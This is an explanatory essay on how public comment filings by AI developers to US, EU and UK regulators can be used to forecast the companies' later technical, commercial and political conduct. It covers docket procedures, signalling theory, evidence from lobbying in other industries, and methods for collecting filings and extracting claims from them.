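# Public comment filings as evidence for forecasting what AI developers will do

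## What is a public comment filing, and what might it tell a forecaster?

A public comment filing is a written statement that a company sends to a government body in response to a public call for views. American federal agencies issue these calls before they adopt a regulation, or sometimes just to learn about a subject. The European Commission and the British government run consultations for similar purposes. The companies that develop large general-purpose AI models ("labs"), such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, have responded to many of these calls, on copyright, accountability, the open release of models, infrastructure and regulation in general.

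Filings have a date and a company's name on them, and most are public, so a forecaster can compare what a lab told a government with what it later did. But labs write filings to influence an agency, not to inform forecasters, and the procedure shapes what they say and how definite they have to be.

### From notice to response

An American docket is the numbered public file in which an agency keeps its notice and the comments on it. The notice appears in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and sets out the questions, the deadline and the address for replies. Anyone may reply, and the agency then posts the replies, usually on Regulations.gov, a site that most federal agencies share. Some large agencies run their own systems, so *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) had to draw on 16 separate federal sources to assemble 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between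 2016 and 2026.

An agency's duty to commenters depends on the type of notice. For a proposed rule, which is a draft of a binding regulation, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires the agency to publish the draft, invite comments and consider them before it issues the final version. Courts read the act as also requiring a response to significant comments. Agencies often reject the comments they answer. Spangher and colleagues used language models to match comments with agency responses, and found that agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, agreed in part with 11% and disagreed with 35%. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

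In a request for comment (some agencies say "request for information"), the agency asks open questions and commenters answer the ones they care about. There is no draft regulation, and the request need not lead to one. The result is usually a report. Every American docket in the table below is a request for comment.

One of them began on 30 October 2019, when the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) published 13 questions in its *Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2019). The third was whether existing law, including fair use, deals adequately with AI that learns from large volumes of copyrighted material. (Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some copying of protected works without permission.) The office added that its questions did not imply a position. In December it moved the deadline from 16 December to 10 January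 2020. It received 98 comments and published a report summarising them in October 2020. The USPTO reported that most commenters thought fair use law needed no modification, and stated in a disclaimer that it endorsed none of the views it had summarised. It later reissued the report because one commenter had asked it not to rely on their submission, so commenters can withdraw their support for a filing even after it is public.

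Similarly, in January 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for information about the security of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues then wrote an overview of the responses for NIST.

A lab that comments on a proposed rule has to respond to specific wording with specific costs, while a lab that answers a request can stay general. To test what the lab said in answer to a request, a forecaster has to wait for a separate event, such as a bill, a lawsuit or a model release, perhaps years later.

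European consultations fall somewhere in between. The Commission often consults while it is still preparing a law or a set of guidelines. It commonly asks closed questions, leaves room for a longer paper, and publishes a summary afterwards. A British department usually sets out options in a consultation paper, sometimes naming the one it prefers, and later publishes a government response. A lab may thus be reacting to a fairly concrete plan in London or Brussels before any draft law exists. The American act does not apply to either. Answers to closed questions are easier to compare across companies than essays are, but they contain less of each company's own reasoning.

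### The main dockets

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for AI-related notices and got 208 results. They kept 40 dockets at 10 agencies that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. Labs did not file in all 40, and a handful of the dockets are the most useful for comparing what labs say in filings with what they do.

The questions governments ask have changed with the politics. In April 2023 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, asked which mechanisms could create earned trust in AI systems. The Benton Institute's *NTIA Receives More Than 1,400 Comments on AI Accountability Policy* (2023) reported roughly 1,447 comments. That August, the U.S. Copyright Office asked about training on copyrighted works, disclosure and the legal status of AI outputs in *Artificial Intelligence and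 Copyright* (2023). It also set a second deadline for reply comments, so a lab could answer the questions first and respond to its opponents' comments later. In February 2024, after President Biden had ordered a report on open weights, the NTIA requested comments on the subject in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Open weights means publishing a model's trained parameters so that others can run and change it.

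A year later the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) was collecting ideas for President Trump's AI Action Plan. One stated aim of the plan was to ensure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements do not hamper private sector AI innovation", according to *Comments Received in Response to …*, the page where NITRD, a federal office for computing research, posted the replies. In September 2025 the OSTP's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) went further and invited the public to name federal rules that needlessly hinder AI. NIST's request on agents (2026) was more technical, and NIST wrote that the replies might inform guidelines and methods for measuring security.

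| Docket or consultation | Opened | What the government asked | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| USPTO, intellectual property and AI | October 2019 | Does existing law cover training on copyrighted works, among 13 questions | 98 |
| European Commission, White Paper on AI | February 2020 | Whether and how the EU should regulate AI | over 1,200 |
| NTIA, AI accountability | April 2023 | Which mechanisms can earn trust in AI systems | about 1,447 |
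| U.S. Copyright Office, AI and copyright | August 2023 | Training, disclosure, status of AI outputs | over 10,000 |
| NTIA, open weights | February 2024 | Risks, benefits and policy for widely available weights | over 300 |
| European Commission, general-purpose AI | July 2024 | What rules and a code of practice for general-purpose models should contain | about 430 |
| UK government, copyright and AI | December 2024 | Whether to permit training unless the rights holder opts out | over 11,500 |
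| OSTP, AI Action Plan | February 2025 | Which actions the plan should give priority | 10,068 published |
| OSTP, regulatory reform | September 2025 | Which federal rules unnecessarily hinder AI | — |
| NIST, security of AI agents | January 2026 | Threats, safeguards, and how government can help | over 80 substantive |

A lab that was asked in 2023 how AI can earn trust and in 2025 which rules are in its way would have written two different filings even if its views had not changed. Anyone comparing the filings needs to consider the question each one answered.

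The totals are not directly comparable. NITRD removed duplicates and non-responsive submissions before counting 10,068. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, the Technology Policy Institute counted only the comments in the agent docket that it considered substantive. A large total also doesn't mean that many companies commented. Tran and colleagues obtained 13,698 comments from their 40 dockets and dropped the 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, about 80% of which came from individuals. After further exclusions, 2,664 comments remained, 709 of them from businesses of all kinds. In the patent office's docket, 15 of the 98 comments came from companies. So the evidence on any one lab is a small set of documents that one person can read in full.

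### Who writes and signs a filing

OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence* is a 13-page legal brief to the patent office on question 3 alone. Four people signed it: Cullen O'Keefe, a research scientist working on policy; David Lansky, the general counsel; Jack Clark, the policy director; and Christine Payne, a member of the technical staff. Payne had also written OpenAI's announcement of MuseNet, a music generator that the company used in the filing as one of its examples of training on existing works.

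The general counsel's name suggests that the company was ready to defend the fair use argument, and Payne's name suggests that someone who knew how the models learned had seen the technical description. Signatories may later leave, as Clark did before co-founding Anthropic, a competitor, but the position he had signed remained OpenAI's.

Five years later the form had changed, and Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, addressed the company's reply on regulatory reform to the head of OSTP by name, as a memorandum from one official to another. It is dated 27 October 2025, OSTP's deadline. Anthropic (2026) also dated its filing on AI agents to the day of NIST's deadline, 9 March. A forecaster can usually treat the closing date as the date of the position, but the drafting will have begun earlier.

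Labs also comment through industry bodies, and sometimes only through them. The USPTO's *Federal register notices* page lists the commenters in the 2019–20 docket. They include OpenAI and trade associations such as the Computer & Communications Industry Association, but Google, Microsoft and Facebook (now Meta) are not listed under their own names. The agent docket contains both Anthropic's own filing and *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which several labs belong. An association's text is a compromise among its members, so it is risky to attribute any one sentence to a particular member.

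Companies also rely on their own word more than most other organisations do. Tran and colleagues found that comments from governments, civil society groups, trade associations and universities contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. The finding covers businesses in general, and the researchers did not examine what each citation was for. But it is consistent with the labs' filings, where much of the interesting material concerns the company's own practice and has no outside source. Companies will also leave out confidential details, because NIST warned commenters that it would post their submissions "without change or redaction".

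### Five types of claim

A filing of a dozen pages is too long to check as a whole, but a forecaster can check it one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement from the filing, worded so that later evidence can show whether the developer's conduct matched it. There are five types of claim, each shown here with an invented example.

- Description of present practice: "We test every new model for dangerous biological knowledge before release."
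- Plan or commitment: "We will publish the weights of our next model this year."
- Policy preference: "Congress should require a licence for the largest training runs."
- Legal position: "Training a model on published books is fair use."
- Conditional warning: "If this bill becomes law, we will withdraw our service from the state."

The types differ in what could prove them wrong. A description can be false on the day the lab files it, and the evidence may already exist inside the company. A commitment can only be checked later, and is easier to check if it has a deadline. A policy preference is tested when a legislator introduces a bill close to what the lab asked for, and the lab has to support it, oppose it or keep quiet. A legal position is treated here as evidence of what the lab will do, not of how judges will rule. It suggests that the lab will keep training in the same way and make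 the same argument when somebody sues, and a court's rejection of the argument wouldn't mean the lab had abandoned it. A warning about a bill is harder to test, because if the bill fails, nobody learns whether the lab meant it.

A single filing can contain more than one type of statement. In its filing to the patent office, OpenAI took the legal position that training is fair use under current law and, a few pages later, expressed a policy preference that the authorities settle the question. The company could abandon either while keeping the other.

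### Three kinds of behaviour

The other side of the comparison is what the lab does. Its technical behaviour includes the data it trains on, the tests it runs and how it releases a model. Its commercial behaviour includes deals, construction and sales, such as a licence from a newspaper publisher, a new data centre or a contract with a defence ministry. Its political behaviour is supporting or opposing bills, either openly or through an association.

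Some claims in a filing are easier to check than others. A data centre is hard to hide because it needs land, permits and electricity, and a letter on a bill is often meant to be public. The contents of a training set, however, may stay secret until a court orders the company to disclose them. A forecaster may therefore have to wait years to check a description of training data, but only months to check a stated view on legislation.

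Policy staff and lawyers write most of a filing, and the same people will probably draft the company's letter when a bill on the subject comes up. They do not choose the training data or set the release date. It is therefore reasonable to expect filings to track political behaviour more closely than technical behaviour, though that is a guess to check against the record. A lab that asks Congress for mandatory testing has given some evidence of how it will treat a testing bill, but less evidence of how thoroughly it will test its next model if no bill passes.

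### The forecasting question

Even if a company's later conduct matches a claim in its filing, the filing may still have been useless to a forecaster, because the conduct was predictable anyway. When OpenAI filed with the patent office, it had already trained GPT-2, an early language model, on text from millions of web documents, and it had strong commercial reasons to continue. Somebody who had never read the filing would have predicted in January 2020 that OpenAI would go on training on copyrighted text. A forecast like this, based only on the company's past conduct or interests, is the baseline that the filing has to improve on. In this case, the filing could only improve on it by adding detail, such as which defence OpenAI would rely on if an author sued.

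The likelihood ratio measures how much a statement improves the forecast. It is the probability that a company would make the statement if it will act in a given way, divided by the probability that it would make the statement if it will not. For example, a hypothetical lab has a 70% baseline chance of publishing its next model's weights, and its filing praises open models. If nine in ten labs that will publish would write such praise, and so would eight in ten that will not, the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.8, or about 1.1, and the forecast rises from 70% to 72%. If the lab also names the model and the month of release, the evidence is stronger. Perhaps three in ten labs that will publish would be that specific, compared with three in a hundred that will not. That ratio is 10, and the forecast rises to about 96%.

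If the lab did publish, both statements would look equally good in a list of kept promises, but only the second would have helped a forecaster much beforehand.

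## Why would a company's filing match its later behaviour, or fail to?

A release date in a filing is good evidence only if labs with no plan to release would hesitate to give one. Whether they would hesitate depends on what they could gain or lose from a false statement. Economists first studied the simplest case, in which the speaker loses nothing by making a false statement.

### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Economists call such messages cheap talk if lying carries no direct penalty for the sender. The receiver knows roughly what the sender wants, so believes a message only if a sender in that position would have reason to be honest.

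Suppose an agency is setting the strictness of a testing rule, on a scale from 0 to 10, and wants the strictness to equal the risk of a lab's models. The risk is either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and only the lab knows which. The lab also wants stricter rules for riskier models, since accidents would hurt its business, but it always prefers a somewhat laxer rule than the agency does. Each side loses one point for every point of difference between the rule and its own ideal.

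If the lab's ideal rule is one point below the agency's, the lab will be honest. A lab with a risk of 8 wants a rule of 7. It gets a rule of 8 if it tells the truth, which is one point too high, and a rule of 4 if it claims a risk of 4, which is three points too low. A lab with a risk of 4 wants a rule of 3 and has no reason to claim a higher risk. The agency can believe both labs even though neither would be penalised for lying.

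If the lab's ideal rule is three points below the agency's, a high-risk lab has a reason to lie. It wants a rule of 5. Telling the truth would get it an 8, while claiming to be low-risk would get it a 4, which is closer. The agency expects this, so it ignores the filing and sets the rule at 6, halfway between 4 and 8. The honest low-risk lab loses most, because it wanted a 1 and would have got a 4 if the agency could have believed it. With these two risk levels, a lab stays honest as long as its ideal is no more than two points below the agency's, which is half the distance between the agency's two preferred rules.

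With more than two possible risk levels, labs also have a reason to be vague. If the risk can be anything from 0 to 10, a lab with even a small bias would always understate it slightly, so the agency can't trust an exact number. Crawford and Sobel showed that the lab then reveals only which of several ranges the risk falls in. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) derives a formula for these ranges when every value is equally likely. In this example, a lab with a one-point bias can convey at most whether its risk is above or below 7, and a lab with a bias of 2.5 points or more can convey nothing. A lab may therefore file a vague comment because the agency wouldn't believe a more precise one.

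A lab can be more credible on questions where it has no stake. In an example that Wolitzky takes from other economists, a seller has two goods and wants to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer learns nothing from praise for both, but can believe the seller about which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Similarly, a lab that wants as little regulation as possible might be honest about which of two equally expensive security tests works better. Wolitzky doubts that the result is robust, because even a small private preference for one good could determine what the seller says.

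A statement in a filing can help a forecaster even if it doesn't help the agency, because the agency wants to know how risky the models are, while the forecaster wants to know what the lab will do. For example, a lab that exaggerates the cost of a testing rule misleads the agency, but it also shows that it will probably oppose a testing bill.

### Costly signals and checkable statements

A signal is an action that costs more for those who would use it to mislead. Suppose the lab with the three-point bias can hire outside testers and publish their results. This costs a low-risk lab the equivalent of one point and a high-risk lab four, because the high-risk lab has to fix its models first. The agency treats any lab without test results as high-risk. Publishing results lowers the rule from 8 to 4, which is four points closer to a low-risk lab's ideal but only two points closer to a high-risk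 lab's. Publishing is therefore worth the cost only for a low-risk lab, so the agency can tell which kind of lab it is dealing with by whether the lab publishes results.

A penalty for lying has a similar effect. The high-risk lab gains two points from a lie that the agency believes, so an expected penalty of more than two points deters it from lying. If the chance of detection is one in ten, the penalty must exceed 20 points, so even a severe law can have little effect when enforcement is weak.

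If the agency can check a statement immediately, the lab can stay silent but cannot lie successfully. A low-risk lab will then show its results, and the agency will suspect a lab that shows nothing. This reasoning works less well for filings, because a lab can stay silent for innocent reasons, such as to protect trade secrets or because the agency didn't ask about the topic in its notice.

Company statements vary in how heavily a lie would be penalised. In a lesson on disclosure, Duke University (2025) contrasts the announcements of major events that listed American companies must file, which outsiders can verify to some extent, with managers' earnings forecasts, which have some legal protection if they turn out wrong. Cheap talk is the extreme case, in which lying carries no penalty. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) models a sender who can combine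 cheap talk with messages that carry a penalty if falsified. A filing usually contains several kinds of statement too. A paragraph on how a lab tests its models may sit next to one on the benefits of AI for humanity, and a forecaster has no reason to trust both equally.

### What a false filing could cost a lab

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction. This can include a voluntary comment to an executive agency such as the NTIA or the patent office. But a prosecutor would have to prove both that the company knew the statement was false and that the statement could have influenced the agency. A prosecutor could conceivably prove this about a description of how a lab filters its training data, but hardly about a view on what Congress should do.

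Section 1001 applies less clearly to comments filed with the Copyright Office, whose 2023 inquiry asked labs most directly about their training data. The office belongs to the Library of Congress, which is usually counted as part of the legislative branch. For that branch, the section covers only administrative matters, such as payments, procurement and documents that the law requires somebody to submit, and investigations or reviews under the authority of a committee, commission or office of Congress. A voluntary comment on AI training doesn't clearly fall into either category. A prosecutor could call the inquiry a review of this kind, or argue that the office was acting as an executive agency. The federal appeals court in Washington wrote in 2012 that the Library is part of the executive branch when it issues copyright regulations and sets royalty rates, but the 2023 inquiry was a study,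 so the comparison is imperfect.

Civil lawsuits are probably a more practical concern. The federal hearsay rule does not exclude a party's own statement when the opponent offers it, so an author who sues a lab over training can try to use the lab's filing as evidence against it. This risk makes filings more accurate but less informative, because company lawyers can be expected to remove factual statements that might cause trouble later. The lawyers also have a reason to keep a filing's legal argument consistent with the one they expect to make in court.

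Investors can also sue if a company misleads them about something material. American securities law partly protects listed companies' forecasts that come with adequate warnings, so a statement about the present again carries more legal risk than a plan. But investors rarely buy shares because of a comment to an agency.

A lab's staff may be harder to mislead than investors. Engineers know whether the company runs the tests it describes, and they can object, resign or talk to a journalist. They are less likely to know whether the chief executive wants the licensing regime the company has recommended.

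Labs deal with the same agencies repeatedly, and an official who catches a company exaggerating may discount its next filing. This matters less if a different official will read that filing, and a new president brings in new officials.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers have studied public comments in accounting, finance, environmental policy and food for much longer than in AI. They have mostly examined what companies ask for, how they argue and how good their evidence is. None of the studies below tracked whether companies kept a set of promises, so they provide only indirect evidence about AI labs.

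Companies' positions are often predictable from their interests. *Towards a Positive Theory of the Determination of Accounting Standards* (Watts and Zimmerman, 1978) tested this on corporate submissions about adjusting accounts for inflation, made to the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets American accounting standards. The paper's model combined taxes, regulation, managers' pay, bookkeeping costs and political costs. It predicted that large firms would favour the change if it lowered their reported earnings, because high profits attract political attention. It also predicted that other firms would oppose the change if the extra bookkeeping was expensive enough to make lobbying worthwhile. The submissions were consistent with the model.

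A company's interests can thus predict both its filing and its conduct. But interests are easy to misread, and they don't always favour less regulation. According to *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999), the chemical company DuPont responded favourably to limits on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer. It owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have expected to gain market share. A lab that asks for licensing might likewise expect the licence to burden its competitors more.

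In *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)*, Libgober and Rashin (2023) coded 300 comments on 30 rules from six American financial agencies, mostly from after the 2008 crisis. They classified 80% of the comments as purely informational, meaning that the commenter described consequences or preferences without threatening to involve the courts or Congress. Richer organisations were no more likely to make such threats than poorer ones.

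Libgober and Rashin also worked backwards from lawsuits against the agencies. Virtually every organisation that sued had commented first, and all of these had made a legal threat, so the absence of a threat was good evidence that a commenter would not sue. But only a very small fraction of legal threats led to a lawsuit, which made a threat poor evidence that a commenter would sue.

Some of the unfulfilled threats may have been sincere, because there is no reason to sue once an agency gives way. Opposition alone doesn't seem to make an agency give way, at least at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) compared individual requirements in the EPA's draft and final rules. The agency revised 62% of those with at least one opponent and 68% of those with at least one supporter, a difference that could be due to chance. They did not separate threats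 from other opposition. Both studies concern proposed rules, whereas a lab that answers a request for comment usually has nothing to sue over yet.

It is harder to show that companies exaggerate the costs of regulation. The best-known comparison of predicted and actual costs, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000), covers 28 environmental and workplace safety rules. Regulators' predictions of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for only 3. But Harrington and colleagues excluded industry's estimates, explaining in their working paper that companies might overstate costs strategically.

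The study is still useful here because it measures how often forecasts fail without a company's motive to inflate them. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, since regulators get much of their data from industry. Harrington and colleagues attributed many of the errors to inventions nobody had foreseen, and others to incomplete compliance or estimates meant as a maximum. Before one American limit on a chemical in cattle, the expected loss was at least 17,000 animals, but farmers found ways to adapt and only three cows had to be destroyed.

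Harrington and colleagues cite a 1980 study by the consultants Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, who compared the EPA's and industry's forecasts of spending on pollution control with the spending industries later reported. The EPA's forecasts ranged from 26% below the reported spending to 156% above it, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. The comparison is rough because the data covered whole sectors. If the pattern is real, an industry's prediction of ruinous costs contains a large honest error and a smaller strategic one, and an outsider would have trouble separating them.

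The evidence of selective argument is clearer for food companies. Lauber, McGee and Gilmore (2021), in *Commercial use of evidence in public health policy*, examined 26 submissions by food and drink associations to the World Health Organization between 2016 and 2018. They found 114 factual claims about regulation and its alternatives, and could identify a cited source for 56 of them. Those 56 claims drew on 39 sources, two thirds of which had industry funding or other links to the industry. Only six claims, all from the International Council of Beverages Associations, relied on research that was both independent and peer-reviewed, and the researchers judged that none of the six represented its source properly.

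One of those claims concerned a tax on sugary drinks in Berkeley, California. The association reported that people were consuming only six fewer calories a day from taxed drinks and 32 more from untaxed ones. Those numbers were in the study it cited, so the claim would have passed a check of whether they were real. But the association left out the study's finding that sales of sugary drinks had fallen by 9.6% and sales of water had risen by 15.6%.

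Lauber and colleagues had no comparison group, so their study can't show whether campaigners or governments treat evidence any better. Tran and colleagues did compare businesses with other organisations, but their citation counts measure quantity, not accuracy.

Comments from a company's allies may not be independent evidence either. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched comments on American federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from large companies' charitable foundations. A non-profit that had received a grant in the previous year was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as its donor. Chicago Booth's summary of the research gives the threshold for a grant as $5,000. Recent grantees' comments were also closer in content to the donor's than other non-profits' comments were, and closer than the same pair's comments were at other times.

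Bertrand and colleagues offer two explanations. Companies may be buying comments, or they may be funding groups that already agree with them and could not otherwise afford to take part. They point out that the second explanation would require companies to time their grants precisely to when a group happens to agree with them on a particular rule. Under either explanation, a non-profit's agreement with a lab that funds it is not an independent reason to believe the lab.

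### Four reasons for a mismatch

A company that writes one thing and does another has not necessarily lied. Its filing was insincere only if, when it filed, the company knew a description was false or did not intend to carry out a stated plan. The best evidence of insincerity is a document written before the filing, such as an email or a contract, but outsiders usually see these only after a lawsuit or a leak. A pattern of errors that all favour the company only suggests insincerity, because regulators with no such motive have often overestimated costs too.

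Circumstances may also change after a company files. In 1986 nobody was producing the coolant HFC-134a commercially, but from 1991 most new American cars with air conditioning used it. A car maker that warned in 1986 that it couldn't do without CFCs might have been sincere. For a lab, the change could be a court ruling, a competitor's release or a dangerous result in testing. Something relevant nearly always happens between a filing and a decision years later, so a lab can nearly always offer this explanation. It is more convincing if the lab named the condition in advance, or if other labs in the same situation changed course at the same time.

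A company may also depart from its filing because its leadership changed, which is easier to date. A new chief executive or general counsel can abandon a predecessor's policy without anyone having been dishonest, because a filing does not bind the next management. If new leadership is the reason, other inherited policies should change at around the same time. The departure of a signatory, such as Jack Clark's from OpenAI, is weaker evidence for this explanation.

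A filing can also fail to match a company's behaviour because the people who write it are not the people who make the decisions. A policy team may sincerely describe a testing procedure that the product team has already shortened. To outsiders this looks the same as insincerity, because the description was false when it was filed and the only difference is what the writers knew. In an intermediate case, lawyers avoid asking the engineers a question because they would rather not have to report the answer.

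The reason for a mismatch affects how to read the same company's next filing. If the company is proven to have lied, a forecaster should also distrust its other unverified statements. If the company was divided internally, its policy team's statements about legislation may still be reliable, even if the team's statements about engineering are not. If the leadership has changed, the older filings lose most of their value as evidence, and the new ones have no track record yet.

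### Predictions for each type of claim

If these costs and incentives matter, the five types of claim should perform differently.

| Claim type | Prediction | Evidence against the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Description of present practice | Labs rarely state outright falsehoods, but leave out embarrassing or secret facts | Court records often contradict specific descriptions |
| Plan or commitment | Labs keep specific, dated plans more often than general ones, especially where the plan is profitable | Labs keep vague and specific plans at the same rate |
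| Policy preference | A request for a specific measure predicts support for a matching bill; general support for regulation predicts little | General supporters back costly bills as often as those who asked for the measure |
| Legal position | Labs repeat the argument in court and continue the practice it defends | Labs abandon the argument without a ruling, a settlement or a change in the law |
| Conditional warning | Labs seldom give warnings, and seldom carry them out when the condition is met | Labs usually carry them out |

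The prediction about descriptions depends most on the threat of exposure. It should hold best for facts that many employees know, and less well where a policy team relies on what another department tells it. The prediction about warnings is the least secure, because it extends a finding about threats to sue financial regulators to other kinds of threat, such as withdrawing a product. There may also be very few cases in which the condition in a warning was met.

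Commercial interests alone could make several of these predictions come true. The most useful cases are therefore pairs of labs with similar businesses that took different positions in the same docket. If their later conduct differed in the way their filings did, the filings contained information that a forecaster could not have got from the companies' interests.

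## How are filings collected and turned into claims that can be checked?

A researcher comparing what several labs told the same agency needs every filing the labs sent to its docket and a consistent way to decide whether each statement came true. The research teams described below each did part of this work for another purpose. Their error rates show which steps need the most care.

### Finding and downloading the filings

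Collecting filings starts with a list of dockets. Tran and colleagues found their 40 by searching the Federal Register for eight terms, including "artificial intelligence", "large language model" and "open model weights", and then reading the notices. They left out dockets without a government response because they wanted to study inquiries that agencies had taken seriously. A forecaster has no reason to do the same, since a lab's statement about its plans is just as informative if the agency later abandoned the inquiry. Searching for AI terms can also miss relevant dockets. A notice about connecting large electricity users to the grid may matter a lot to a lab building data centres without mentioning AI, so it helps to search for the labs' names as well.

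Comments are spread across different websites. NITRD, for example, posted the AI Action Plan responses on its own site. Ready-made collections also have gaps. The DOCKET collection does not cover the Copyright Office, the USPTO or the OSTP, which ran several of the most important AI inquiries. About 72% of its comments went to a single agency, the Federal Communications Commission, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet run their matching system on those comments.

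They also lost many comments for technical reasons. About 71% of the comments from Regulations.gov yielded text that their software could analyse. The share was 95% for the NTIA but only 43% for NIST, whose dockets include the one on AI agents. Most of the unusable records were nearly empty or had their text in an attachment that the software couldn't read. Labs usually attach a PDF, so their comments may be lost more often than those of individuals who type into a web form.

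It is therefore safer to download the labs' filings one by one and save the docket number, comment identifier, submission date and original file for each. For instance, OpenAI's 2023 filing on accountability belongs to docket NTIA-2023-0005, according to the Benton Institute, and OpenAI also has a copy on its website. A company can edit or delete its own web page, so the agency's copy is the better source where there is one.

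If an agency has not published a comment, anyone can request it under the Freedom of Information Act. Tran and colleagues requested 146 comments this way. But the act exempts confidential commercial information, so a request is unlikely to produce anything a lab has marked as a trade secret.

### Duplicates, subsidiaries and associations

Studies of whole dockets have to deal with mass campaigns, in which thousands of people send the same letter. The largest that Spangher and colleagues found had about 98,000 copies. They grouped similar comments with MinHash, a method that breaks each text into short overlapping pieces and estimates how many pieces two texts share. This works for form letters with small edits, but it can miss a campaign whose letters use different synonyms and sentence orders.

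Tran and colleagues instead counted the character insertions and deletions needed to turn one comment into another. Suppose two 1,000-character comments differ only in one 100-character passage. Turning one into the other takes 100 deletions and 100 insertions, or 200 changes against a combined length of 2,000 characters. The comments are therefore 90% similar, which is the threshold above which the researchers treated comments as duplicates.

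Labs rarely take part in such campaigns, and this threshold could hide important changes in their filings. If a lab sent an agency a corrected version that changed "will" to "may", the two texts would be almost identical, but the change might be the most informative thing in the docket. A researcher should keep both versions and link them, and do the same when a lab reuses a paragraph in several dockets. The reused paragraph counts as one repeated claim, since the copies are not independent evidence.

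The rules for what to exclude also have to change. Tran and colleagues dropped short comments and every attachment after the first. They had looked through the 165 submissions with several attachments and found mainly duplicates and supporting material, such as research papers. For labs, the supporting material can be more useful than the letter. When OpenAI's chief executive answered senators' written questions in *Questions for the Record* (Altman, 2023), he enclosed the whole system card for GPT-4, which describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI had run.

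Next, the researcher has to link each filing to a lab. Google may appear in one docket as Google LLC, in another as Google Inc. and in a third through its subsidiary DeepMind. Tran and colleagues had an AI tool look up each organisation, connect subsidiaries to their parents and assign an industry code, and it got 84 of 100 test cases right. There are few enough labs to do this by hand. A subsidiary's filing should count for the parent only if the parent owned the subsidiary when it filed. An investment is not enough, so OpenAI's filings should not count as Microsoft's even though Microsoft has a stake in OpenAI.

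Filings by trade associations and think tanks are harder to link to individual developers. In 2024 the Center for Data Innovation advised the NTIA to be "agnostic" between open and closed models when imposing requirements. According to ITIF's *Public Interest Group Offers New Liability Regime for Closed AI Foundation Models* (2024), Google, Microsoft and Meta all supported the centre. Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 model, while Google's DeepMind and Microsoft's partner OpenAI kept their models mostly closed. All three supporters could accept neutrality, so the centre's advice is weak evidence of what any of them would do.

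An association can also take a different position from a lab in the same docket. In the 2023 accountability inquiry, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) favoured risk-based rules that would fill gaps in existing law, while OpenAI supported licensing. It is probably best to keep association filings in a separate table, with a list of each association's members on the filing date, and to attribute a statement to a lab only if the lab signed or endorsed it.

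Excluding trade associations entirely would lose some of the industry's legal reasoning. Tran and colleagues found that trade associations and coalitions cited legal sources at about 3.3 times the rate of businesses in comments of equal length, and government documents at about 2.3 times the rate. They suggest that companies may argue informally and leave the legal arguments to their associations.

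### What the public record leaves out

Labs also talk to officials in private. Some governments publish lists of meetings, as the European Commission does for its senior officials, but the date and topic of a meeting do not show what the company asked for. Missing these requests can distort the comparison between a lab's filings and its conduct. If a lab supports testing in its filing but asks for an exemption in a meeting, its later opposition to a testing bill looks like a change of mind, even though its position had not changed.

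Published filings can also omit material that was submitted. NITRD tried to remove proprietary and copyrighted material and sensitive personal information from the Action Plan responses before posting them, so a posted response may be incomplete. In other proceedings, a company may send a public letter with a confidential annex. Companies have the most reason to keep unreleased products, training data and costs confidential, and a forecaster would learn the most from specific statements about these subjects.

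Some labs submit no filing of their own, as Google and Microsoft did not in the patent office's 2019 inquiry. A researcher should record their positions as missing, not as neutral. A lab may also avoid making a promise in writing because it doubts it will keep it. If so, the promises on record would be more reliable than labs' intentions in general, and a forecaster who applied the rate at which those promises were kept to a silent lab would be too confident.

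Public statements made elsewhere can fill some of the gaps. Altman's answers to the Senate are not in any docket, but they repeat much of OpenAI's filing on accountability almost word for word, and they came from the chief executive personally. A researcher can add such documents to the dataset as long as their origin is clear, because a developer may answer a senator's question differently from an agency's notice.

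### Extracting statements with their quotations

Once the texts are in order, the researcher has to find the statements in them, and language models can help. Tran and colleagues compared a model's extractions with 101 documents that they had marked up by hand. They measured precision, the share of extracted items that are correct, and recall, the share of the items present that the model found. For sentences containing a citation, precision was 82% and recall was 90%. For the authors' affiliations, precision was 76% and recall was 65%, so a search that relied on the model to spot a company's name in the text would miss about a third of the cases.

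It is harder to tell where a claim begins and ends than to spot a citation, which has a visible form such as a link or a footnote. Spangher and colleagues had a language model break comments into 13.6 million claims, which are short statements about an existing or hypothetical rule, and restate each one so that it would make sense on its own. In one check, an annotator agreed with 97 of the 102 labels they could decide, although these came from several steps of the process and the annotator had seen the model's answer first. This method is probably good enough for a study of millions of comments, but it is risky for a lab's filing because a restatement can turn "could be required" into "should be required", which may lead to a different verdict.

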